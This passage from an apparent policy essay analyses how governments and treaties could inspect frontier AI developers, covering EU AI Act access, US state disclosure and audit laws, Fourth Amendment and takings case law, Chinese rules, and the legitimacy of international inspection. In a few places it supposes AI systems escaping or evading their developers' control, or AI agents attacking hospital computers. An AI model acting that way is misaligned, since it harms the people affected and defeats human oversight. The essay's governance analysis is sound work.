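The members of parliament have the more straightforward reading of the law for a model that never leaves the laboratory, but the Commission's position seems stronger if the developer already sells the same model, or a closely related one, in Europe. If the critics are right, the Commission would get deep access only after the stage when an outside evaluator could do the most good.

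The EU's attempt to test Anthropic's Mythos model also raises the possibility that the EU could one day order an American company to give access that the US government has forbidden. Anthropic offered access to the EU's cybersecurity agency in late May, but the two sides negotiated for months over its type and scope. Meanwhile, the White House restricted foreign access to the model. In September the agency was testing Mythos 5 but could not get access to the newer Mythos 5.1, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026). This access was voluntary and went to a different body, so it did not test the AI Act's powers.

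The AI Office also needs people who can use the access. It has about 125 staff for all its work, which the critics consider far too few. A panel of 60 independent experts advises it, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. Etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission is building secure environments where it can test advanced models itself.

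### Disclosure and audits in American states

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act will apply similar duties from January 1, 2027 to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, but will give them only 72 hours to report an incident. Its fines reach $1 million for a first violation, a negligible amount for a company with a turnover of 30 billion.

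Both laws mainly require developers to describe their own practices. Suppose a developer publishes a promise to test every model before its staff use it, then skips the tests for one model. No one could tell this from the published promise. The state may learn about the skipped tests from a whistleblower or after an accident, but an auditor could find out by comparing the promise with the test records.

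Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the start of 2027 and requires annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028. It is the first state law to require such audits, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Unlike the White House Accord, it makes the audits a legal duty. How much the law achieves will depend on the auditors' independence and access, as with voluntary audits, but developers will have to continue the required audits even if they dislike the results.

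An audit requirement also means the state need not send in its own officials. Some constitutional objections may remain, because American courts can treat a private person who searches on the government's orders as a government agent. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Supreme Court applied the constitutional limits on searches to drug tests by private railroads, because federal rules required or encouraged the tests.

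### Inspectors at the door of an AI laboratory

If Congress created an agency to inspect AI laboratories, its officials might arrive unannounced at one in San Francisco and ask to see the server room and training logs. They could go in if the company agreed. If it refused, it could invoke the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, which forbids unreasonable searches of a company's private areas as well as people's homes.

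The leading case is *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978). A federal workplace safety inspector asked to look around the working areas of an electrical and plumbing business. Nobody had complained about the business, and its owner refused to let him in without a warrant. The law allowed such inspections without a warrant, but the Supreme Court held that part of it unconstitutional.

The Court lets an inspector get a warrant without evidence that the particular business has broken the law. The inspector need only show that the agency chose the business under a neutral plan, such as one that selects workplaces by industry and accident rate. A judge can also issue the warrant without telling the business, so the inspection can still be a surprise.

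Some industries have weaker protection against searches because the government regulates them so closely that their owners cannot expect much privacy. In *New York v. Burger* (1987), police had inspected a Brooklyn junkyard without a warrant and found stolen cars and parts. The Supreme Court allowed such searches of closely regulated businesses on three conditions. The government must have a substantial interest in regulating the business, surprise inspections without a warrant must be necessary to that regulation, and the law must limit their time, place and scope well enough to substitute for a warrant.

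An AI inspection law could probably meet the first condition, since an AI system that escapes control can harm people far from the laboratory. The second is harder to meet. A developer can delete or move files in seconds, which is a good reason for surprise inspections, but inspectors could also preserve surprise by getting a warrant in secret. Congress could meet the third by specifying, for example, that inspectors may come during working hours and look at chips and logs of large training runs, but may not read unrelated files.

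But the government would first have to show that AI development is a closely regulated industry. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Court said it had recognized only four: selling liquor, dealing in firearms, mining and running a junkyard. It refused to add hotels, even though cities have regulated them for centuries. On that reasoning, a few state laws about publishing safety policies are not enough to add AI.

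Two arguments favor letting the government inspect AI developers without a warrant. In *Patel*, the Court emphasized that running a hotel poses no clear and significant risk to public welfare, but many of the people who build advanced AI say that advanced AI does pose such a risk. And in *Donovan v. Dewey* (1981), a case about mines, the Court said that an industry doesn't need a long history of regulation to qualify, and gave nuclear power as an example of a new and dangerous industry. If Congress passed a detailed licensing system for frontier AI, the government would have a reasonable case. Without such a system, inspectors would be wise to get a warrant.

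*Patel* also limits demands for records. Los Angeles had required hotels to show police their guest registers on the spot, and a hotel owner who refused could go to jail. The Court held that the owner must first have a chance to ask a neutral decision-maker, such as an administrative judge, whether the demand is lawful. If the police fear that the owner will alter the register in the meantime, they can guard it until the hearing.

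Guarding a room protects a paper register but not a training log that an employee in another city can edit. An AI law could therefore require developers to deposit cryptographic commitments to their logs as they create them. The company could then keep the logs while it argued before a judge, and the inspectors could tell afterwards whether anyone had changed them.

Officials can enter without a warrant in an emergency. If a laboratory's AI agents were attacking hospital computers, officials would not have to wait for a judge. That exception ends with the emergency, so it would not justify regular inspections.

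### Trade secrets and compensation

Even a lawful inspection can cost the government money if it exposes a company's secrets. To sell pesticides, Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency health and safety data. It sued when a new law allowed the agency to disclose some of the data and use it to assess competitors' products. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property, which the government may not take for public use without paying.

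The result depended on the law in force when Monsanto submitted each set of data. From 1972 to 1978, the law guaranteed confidentiality for data that companies marked as trade secrets, so disclosing those data could be a taking. After 1978, the law specified how the agency could use and disclose data. Monsanto submitted its later data knowing those terms, in return for permission to sell its products, so it had no takings claim for those data.

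An AI inspection law should therefore state from the start what officials may learn, whom they may tell and what they may publish. A developer that released a model after that would have a weak claim for compensation if officials kept to those terms. The rule does not forbid officials from publishing a training method they promised to keep secret, but the government might then owe the developer a very large sum, because a trade secret loses its legal protection once it is public.

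Even a law with clear terms might be struck down if it demanded too much. Massachusetts required tobacco companies to report the ingredients of each cigarette brand and allowed the state to publish them. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), a federal appeals court struck the law down as a taking, although the companies knew the terms and could have stopped selling cigarettes in the state. A law that made developers publish their training recipes might fail for the same reason. A law that let inspectors read the recipes in confidence would be much more likely to survive a legal challenge.

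A law requiring a company to host a permanent evaluator in its offices might also count as a taking of property. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the Supreme Court held that California had taken farmers' property by letting union organizers onto their land for up to three hours a day, 120 days a year. It added that ordinary health and safety inspections would generally not be takings. An embedded evaluator would fall between these two kinds of access, since the evaluator would check safety but might work for a private organization and stay for years. Lawmakers could reduce the risk by making acceptance of the evaluator a condition of a license, or by using government examiners, as in banks.

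### What Chinese regulators can examine

China's rules give officials broad access with fewer procedural steps. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, require companies to cooperate when regulators inspect them. On request, a company must explain the source, amount and type of its training data, how it labeled the data and how its algorithms work. It must also provide the technical support and data that the regulators need. Officials must protect trade secrets and personal information, but the measures do not provide for court review before the company complies.

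Services that could influence public opinion must also pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. A 2024 technical standard calls for developers to check at least 4,000 randomly chosen items of training data by hand, at least 96% of which must be acceptable. Companies can do the security assessment themselves or hire an outside organization. Regulators test models too. In 2024 an employee of an AI company in Hangzhou told the Financial Times that officials had come to its office and carried out their audit in a conference room. The company failed the first time, and the process took months.

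These checks focus on what a model says, especially about politics, and on its training data. They are much less useful for judging whether a model could help someone build a weapon or could evade its developers' control. The measures also apply only to services for the public in mainland China, so they don't cover a model that a company trains and uses internally. Chinese officials have wide powers, but the measures give independent evaluators no continuing role during training, and China has nothing like METR's position at Anthropic.

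The difference in procedure could complicate an agreement between China and the United States to inspect each other's developers. The Chinese government could probably order a company to admit inspectors the same day, but an American company could refuse and force the US government to go to court.

### Foreign inspectors on American property

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the United States already has to let foreign inspectors into private factories. A treaty cannot override the Fourth Amendment, so Congress passed the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998 so that these inspections would comply with American law.

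Under the act, the government must first notify the owner of the site and ask for permission, which the owner can refuse without giving a reason. If the owner refuses a routine inspection, the government asks a judge for an administrative warrant. As in *Barlow's*, the government does not need evidence of wrongdoing and can rely on the convention's neutral rules for choosing sites. The judge normally hears only the government's side. American officials accompany the foreign team throughout the inspection.

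A challenge inspection, in which another country accuses the United States of a violation, requires a criminal search warrant if the site's owner refuses entry. To get one, the government has to show probable cause, meaning good reason to believe that inspectors will find evidence of a crime. American officials would then be in the strange position of having to persuade a judge that a foreign government's accusation against an American site is plausible.

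For AI, whether a judge issued a warrant could depend on how Congress defined the crime. Suppose Chinese satellites found a large data center in Texas that the United States had not declared. The pictures would prove only that the building existed. A judge might refuse the warrant if only a forbidden training run were a crime, but the same pictures might be enough if failing to declare a large data center were also a crime.

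The law also protects business secrets. A company can seek compensation from the US government if inspectors wrongly disclose its confidential information, since it has little hope of suing a foreign inspector who has gone home. When the Senate approved the convention in 1997, it insisted that no samples collected in the United States leave the country for analysis. A similar condition for AI would keep training records in the United States, which would rule out the proposal by Harack and colleagues to send them to a neutral data center abroad.

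The president can also refuse any inspection that may threaten national security. The president seldom has reason to use this power for a chemical factory, but would have one for every inspection of an AI data center that also does military work. China could respond to each American refusal by refusing an inspection itself.

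## What would make an inspection legitimate

If Congress passed a law admitting Chinese inspectors to American data centers, and judges issued the warrants, the inspections would be legal. But a user whose messages the inspectors read, or a country that had no say in the inspection treaty, could still question whether the inspections were legitimate.

### A standard short of justice

Buchanan and Keohane ask what makes bodies such as the World Trade Organization (WTO) legitimate, since they make rules for states without being governments. An international AI inspectorate would be another such body. Their standard for legitimacy is deliberately lower than full justice. Governments disagree about what justice requires, and if each supported only institutions it considered fully just, few institutions would survive to make the world fairer. A lower standard lets people with different moral views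 support the same institution for moral reasons, and that support may last longer than support based on self-interest.

They reject the consent of states and two other simple standards. The consent of democracies is better, but a weak democracy may have no real choice about joining, and democratic governments tend to neglect foreigners. Global democracy would give everyone a say, but the institutions and shared political community it needs do not exist. They propose instead a "Complex Standard" that combines several conditions.

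| Condition | What Buchanan and Keohane require | What it could mean for an AI inspectorate |
|---|---|---|
| Democratic consent | Democracies that respect rights continue to consent, though not every one has to | Members reaffirm the treaty from time to time |
| Minimal moral acceptability | The institution does not persist in violating the least controversial human rights | Inspectors do not help a government jail its critics |
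| Comparative benefit | It provides benefits that people could not otherwise get, and no feasible alternative is much better | Inspectors find violations that satellites and national regulators would miss |
| Institutional integrity | Its conduct does not depart grossly from its own procedures and goals | Inspectors do not spy for their governments |
| Epistemic virtues | It produces reliable information, gives it to those who hold it to account, and lets outsiders challenge who those people are and what standards they apply | Outsiders can learn how inspections work and argue for different rules |

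The more fully an institution meets the three conditions in the middle of the table, the stronger its claim to legitimacy. Buchanan and Keohane allow that an institution might fail one or two of them and still be legitimate if there is no feasible alternative, doing without it would be grim, and it has the means and the will to correct its failing. Someone who expects advanced AI to kill everyone may think an inspectorate always meets the first two of these requirements, so the third is the one to insist on. Emergency powers without a working way to correct abuses would not qualify for this exception.

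The standard is hard to apply to a treaty between the United States and China. China is not a democracy, so its consent would not count under the first condition, although no such treaty could work without it. One option is to treat China's signature as a promise by the Chinese government, on stated terms, but not as consent by the people whom inspectors would monitor.

Secrecy is a second difficulty, because inspectors have to protect what they learn. Buchanan and Keohane accept that openness can do harm, but they want a strong presumption in its favor. They compare an institution that withholds information to a used-car seller who won't let a mechanic examine the car. Inspectors would make the same comparison about a company that kept them out, so they can hardly object when outsiders make it about them.

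### Consent, reciprocity and equal treatment

Consent gives a government or company a reason to cooperate, and stating the terms of that consent lets everyone see when inspectors exceed them. But always requiring consent would give the inspected party a veto, even though most of the people a dangerous model might harm work for neither the developer nor its government. If a model could help someone start an epidemic, a legislature can reasonably override the developer's refusal to admit evaluators, because the legislature represents at least some of the people at risk.

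States have no common legislature. Lefkowitz (2016), in *Democracy, Legitimacy, and Global Governance*, discusses the problem that equal votes may be unfair when some states have far more at stake, and sees an advantage in letting each state decide whether to join an agreement. With AI, it is hard to say which states have more at stake, because a country without data centers loses little by accepting inspection but could lose as much as any other in a catastrophe. Its consent would count for much only if it could refuse without ruinous consequences and reconsider at fixed intervals.

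Under reciprocity, each side accepts what it asks of the other, which gives both a reason not to make abusive demands. But a reciprocal arrangement can still be wrong, for example if two governments each let the other read their citizens' messages. Reciprocity also has no obvious meaning for a company, which can't inspect its regulator. The nearest equivalent is a reliable record of what the regulator's evaluators opened and copied. When the EU orders a developer to switch off its own logs, an independent body could keep this record instead, so that a developer that suspected copying could request it as evidence.

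Legitimate inspection would treat everyone under the same rules equally. If inspectors visited Chinese developers every month and American ones once a year, inspection would become a way of slowing down competitors. Membership is also disputed. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (2026) describes the main Western-led AI bodies as clubs for states that share certain values, while WAICO, a Chinese initiative, presents itself as open to any sovereign state. But open membership does not guarantee equal inspection. Nearly every country belongs to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which requires full safeguards only of members without nuclear weapons.

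Inspecting everyone identically would be wasteful, because a university with 20 chips is less dangerous than a company with a million. An AI agreement could tie the depth of inspection to something measurable, such as compute or tested capabilities, and require public reasons for any exception.

### Limits on inspectors

Necessity rules out access when a less intrusive method would answer the same question. Proportionality requires that the harm an inspection does be in keeping with the danger it guards against, but an extreme danger can make almost anything seem proportionate. Suppose an official believes that searching the homes of 10,000 AI researchers would reduce the chance of human extinction by one in a million. With 8 billion people alive, that is equivalent to saving 8,000 lives on average, so the searches seem proportionate.

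But nobody can measure a reduction that small, and the official has just assumed it. Proportionality would require evidence that a measure works before anyone counted its benefits. Some measures should also be off limits regardless of the calculation, and the requirement of minimal moral acceptability is meant to exclude them.

How much access is necessary also depends on the technology. Because much of the hardware in Ansari's survey is still immature, states may need resident inspectors today for something that chips could report in a few years. A right of access justified by a lack of mature technology should expire on a fixed date, after which the inspecting side would have to show that it still needed the access.

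A host that opens its records to prove one thing has not agreed to let inspectors use them for anything else. The United States went beyond this limit in Iraq. The limit is hardest to defend when inspectors happen to find something terrible, such as a plan to release a pathogen. An agreement could make exceptions for a few named emergencies of that kind and forbid every other use, including trade policy and prosecutions for unrelated offenses. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues forbids inspectors to take data out of a training facility and calls for a log of who sees sensitive records. These rules need penalties as well as technical tools, because technical tools can't stop an official from misusing what he remembers.

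Inspectors should have no stake in the result, since an inspector who hopes to find a violation may read doubtful evidence as proof. But a strict rule against such stakes would exclude many qualified people, as it would in company audits. Funding can also bias an inspectorate, so an impartial one would need funding that no inspected party could withhold. Buchanan and Keohane observe that the World Bank has traditionally been highly accountable to its largest donors and so has had to serve their interests. Under the draft treaty, the members of the governing council would pay for the technical body that coordinates inspections, and each could veto its decisions. At first the only members would be the United States and China, which have the most to inspect.

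### Answering to the inspected and to the public

Even honest inspectors make mistakes, and when violations are rare, most alarms may be false. Suppose inspectors check 1,000 training runs a year, of which five break the rules. If their test catches 90% of violations but wrongly flags 5% of lawful runs, it will produce about 54 alarms, about 50 of them false. An accused developer or state therefore needs to see the evidence and put its case to someone other than the inspectors.

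The drawback is that a violator could finish a forbidden run while its appeal was pending. An agreement could let inspectors halt a run at once, as long as a panel heard the case within days and the inspecting side paid for the lost time if the halt was unjustified. Scher and colleagues use a similar safeguard for rule changes. The head of the technical body can change some limits immediately if waiting would be dangerous, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it. Their draft also includes a process for resolving disputes. But the draft lets either country's inspectors withhold approval for a monitored training run, and its article on training does not require them to give a reason.

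Accountability to the public matters because most of the people at risk will never be party to an agreement or contract. Buchanan and Keohane argue that accountability requires standards, information for the people who apply them, and a way to penalize failure. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) uses a similar test to grade AI governance from "strong" to "failing". METR's work at Anthropic gives the public information and prompts debate, but nobody has to act on its findings, so it would probably rate near the bottom. The EU's powers would rate higher because they include fines, but the top grade requires demonstrated enforcement, and the EU has not announced a fine.

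Publishing everything would defeat the purpose of many inspections, since a full report could reveal a training method or help violators learn what inspectors look for. An inspectorate could still publish its rules, the number of inspections, the names of those who refused inspection and the outcome of each dispute. Judges or legislators with security clearances could read the rest.

### Hard cases

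Scher and colleagues' treaty would begin with the United States and China but bind many more states. States that stayed out could not have AI chips capable of contributing to superintelligence. Those that joined would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors for every monitored training run. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, would not be a party, though Scher and colleagues hope it would accept inspections anyway. A country such as Kenya would have to let foreign inspectors approve its monitored training runs or go without advanced chips, and Buchanan and Keohane would not regard that as a voluntary choice.

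*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) argues that rich countries dominate the discussion and raise the cost of compliance for latecomers. It proposes hearings where others could influence decisions. The draft treaty lets the council choose which other members to invite to its debates, but those members get no vote.

Scher and colleagues want few decision-makers so that the rules can change quickly. That is a fair reason for a small council in an emergency, but not for permanently denying everyone else a vote. The treaty could legitimately bind the United States and China, which would be limiting themselves, long before it could legitimately bind Kenya.

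Scher and colleagues concede that the draft agreement's lighter checks at military data centers could weaken it if others saw them as unfair. The principle of equal treatment counts against this partial exemption, because the danger depends on what a model can do, not on who owns the data center. The argument for it is that armed forces have secrets whose exposure could make war more likely, and that a treaty covering most compute is better than none. That argument supports a narrow exemption that sets the same cap on chips for countries in similar positions and lets inspectors verify the cap. Without a cap, a developer could carry out a forbidden run under a defense contract.

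An inspector from a rival state is not impartial. Between the United States and China this may not matter much, because each side knows the other's bias and can send its own inspectors. People are also more likely to believe a rival that reports finding nothing. But reciprocity makes up for bias only between those two countries. If American and Chinese inspectors had to approve a training run in India, both would come from competitors, and India would have no matching right to inspect the United States or China. A neutral panel should make the decision in such cases, even if the two powers supply the technical staff.

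Companies can consent to inspection of their own weights and code, but a data center also holds other people's secrets. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) describes software that would scan users' prompts and the model's replies for signs of forbidden research. A clause in the terms of service would be poor evidence that users had agreed to this, since few people read the terms. Automatic scanning exposes less than it first appears to, since human reviewers would see only flagged messages, but some of those would be innocent. If a service handled a billion messages a day and the software wrongly flagged one in 10,000, reviewers would receive 100,000 innocent messages every day.

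The company's consent can't justify reading its users' conversations. A law could do so if it required that users be told about the scanning, limited what reviewers could see and kept the results from other agencies. But users in other countries would have had no say in that law.

### When the inspected are researchers

Scher asks how inspectors could enforce the draft treaty's ban on research, since counting chips would not be enough. In one study Scher cites, developers needed the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips to produce about half of the algorithmic innovations behind two well-known models, and Scher knows of no reliable way to find every cluster that small. This leads inspectors toward monitoring the researchers themselves.

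Scher lists 28 ways to check compliance and acknowledges that some might be undesirable. The methods include interviews, sting operations, monitoring software on work computers, review of papers before publication, and secure workplaces where researchers could not have their own devices. Another is the polygraph, which the CIA and the National Security Agency use on their staff although scientists have not established that it screens people reliably. Scher thinks monitoring might apply to tens of thousands of researchers, but estimates of the number of relevant people range from thousands to tens of millions, depending on whether they include all software engineers.

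Scher warns that without adequate safeguards, bad actors could misuse these methods for political repression, suppression of legitimate research and excessive surveillance. If a scientist criticized an authoritarian government, it could accuse the scientist of forbidden research, search their files and tell other countries that it was only keeping its promises. Outsiders would struggle to tell whether the charge was false, because the boundary of the ban would be technical and would change often.

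Some of the proposed safeguards protect the wrong party. Scher suggests that a researcher's home country oversee interviews by foreign inspectors to prevent misconduct. That would help an American scientist facing Chinese inspectors, but it would make things worse for a scientist who was afraid of his own government. Similarly, an international judge appointed with the host country's consent could protect the host from foreign overreach and still approve every search the host wanted.

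Scher and colleagues answer the general charge that their treaty enables authoritarianism by comparing it with the alternative. If a company built a superintelligence that obeyed its owners, they argue, perhaps one to ten people would control it, and almost nothing would stop them from holding power permanently. A reader who shares this forecast has a strong reason to prefer some treaty to none. But the comparison does not show that a treaty needs polygraphs or reviews of unpublished papers, and it does not help someone imprisoned on a false charge. Scher and colleagues also suggest protections such as narrow powers, control by several countries and transparency, but these would all depend on how the treaty worked inside an authoritarian state.

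Other methods carry less risk. Scher considers whistleblowing minimally invasive and suggests offering asylum to whistleblowers and their families to protect them from their own governments. Software could examine code and report only violations, and people would look further only when necessary. If AI systems come to do most AI research, inspectors could monitor those systems instead of people, which Scher expects to raise fewer legal and moral objections.

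For human researchers, minimal moral acceptability suggests a firm rule. An inspectorate should not give a government names or evidence that the government will predictably use for persecution, and it should suspend any method that a government has used for persecution. If it could not enforce this rule, it would do better to inspect chips and large training runs instead, even though it would miss some forbidden research.

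### How a norm takes hold

An inspection can meet all these conditions and still seem outrageous to the people it affects. *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998) explains how such attitudes change. It defines a norm as a standard of appropriate behavior for actors with a given identity, such as states, and divides the life of a norm into three stages.

During emergence, committed people called norm entrepreneurs persuade some countries to adopt the norm. After a tipping point, it spreads in a cascade as other governments join because they want approval and do not want to seem out of place. During internalization, people come to take the norm for granted and stop arguing about it. Women's right to vote followed this pattern. After the Seneca Falls convention of 1848, more than 80 years passed before 20 countries had adopted it, and about 48 more did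 so in the next 20 years.

A norm rarely reaches a tipping point before about a third of states have accepted it, which today would be about 65. Tipping also depends on which states accept it. Finnemore and Sikkink call a state critical if the norm cannot achieve its purpose without that state's support. If 65 countries without frontier developers agreed to AI inspections, very little would change until the United States or China joined them.

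The norm seems to be emerging among companies. One sign of a norm is that those who depart from it feel they have to explain why, as the United States did when it kept using land mines in South Korea. Anthropic likewise gave public reasons for redacting METR's November report. But the US and Chinese governments don't seem to feel any need to explain why they admit no foreign AI inspectors.

*Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) argues that major change in global institutions requires a crisis. The modern rules protecting the wounded in war fit this claim, since they go back to Henry Dunant, who saw the battle of Solferino in 1859. A crisis could bring AI inspections quickly, but governments in a hurry might leave out protections for researchers and small states. Drafting those protections beforehand would make that less likely.

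### Legitimacy or habit

Sislin and Caddell apply the three stages to reconnaissance satellites, and their definition of norms includes those that states establish through shared practice. The stages fit only loosely, because the two critical states launched satellites first and did little to persuade others. Today hardly anyone questions satellite reconnaissance itself, so the norm looks internalized.

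Whether the practice also became legitimate depends partly on what the word means. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) defines legitimacy as recognition, a judgment by the audience that someone exercises power rightfully. Repetition can produce that judgment or mere resignation. Soviet officials were still calling the satellites illegal in 1966, after six years of flights. Centuries of practice did not make norms of racial superiority and imperialism legitimate in the normative sense. Finnemore and Sikkink point out that these norms were once powerful because people believed in them, thought them inevitable or had no choice.

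The better argument for satellite observation is that it helped make arms limits possible, that each superpower accepted from the other what it did itself, and that the 1972 agreements bound both equally. Countries without satellites got only the nonbinding principles of 1986, which left out the right of approval that several had wanted. Their acceptance of the practice probably owes more to habit than to any justification.

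Repeated inspections can still contribute to legitimacy by producing evidence. After 50 inspections, people can know how often inspectors raised false alarms, whether secrets leaked and whether anyone suffered for talking to inspectors. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* also suggests treating resistance as a sign that authorization is missing, the reasons are unclear or people have no way to object. This is a useful alternative to treating resistance as proof of guilt, as the United States did when it took Iraq's refusals as proof of hidden weapons, although some people who resist inspection are hiding something. An AI agreement could have its first inspection rights expire after three years unless members reviewed the record of errors, leaks and complaints and voted to renew them.
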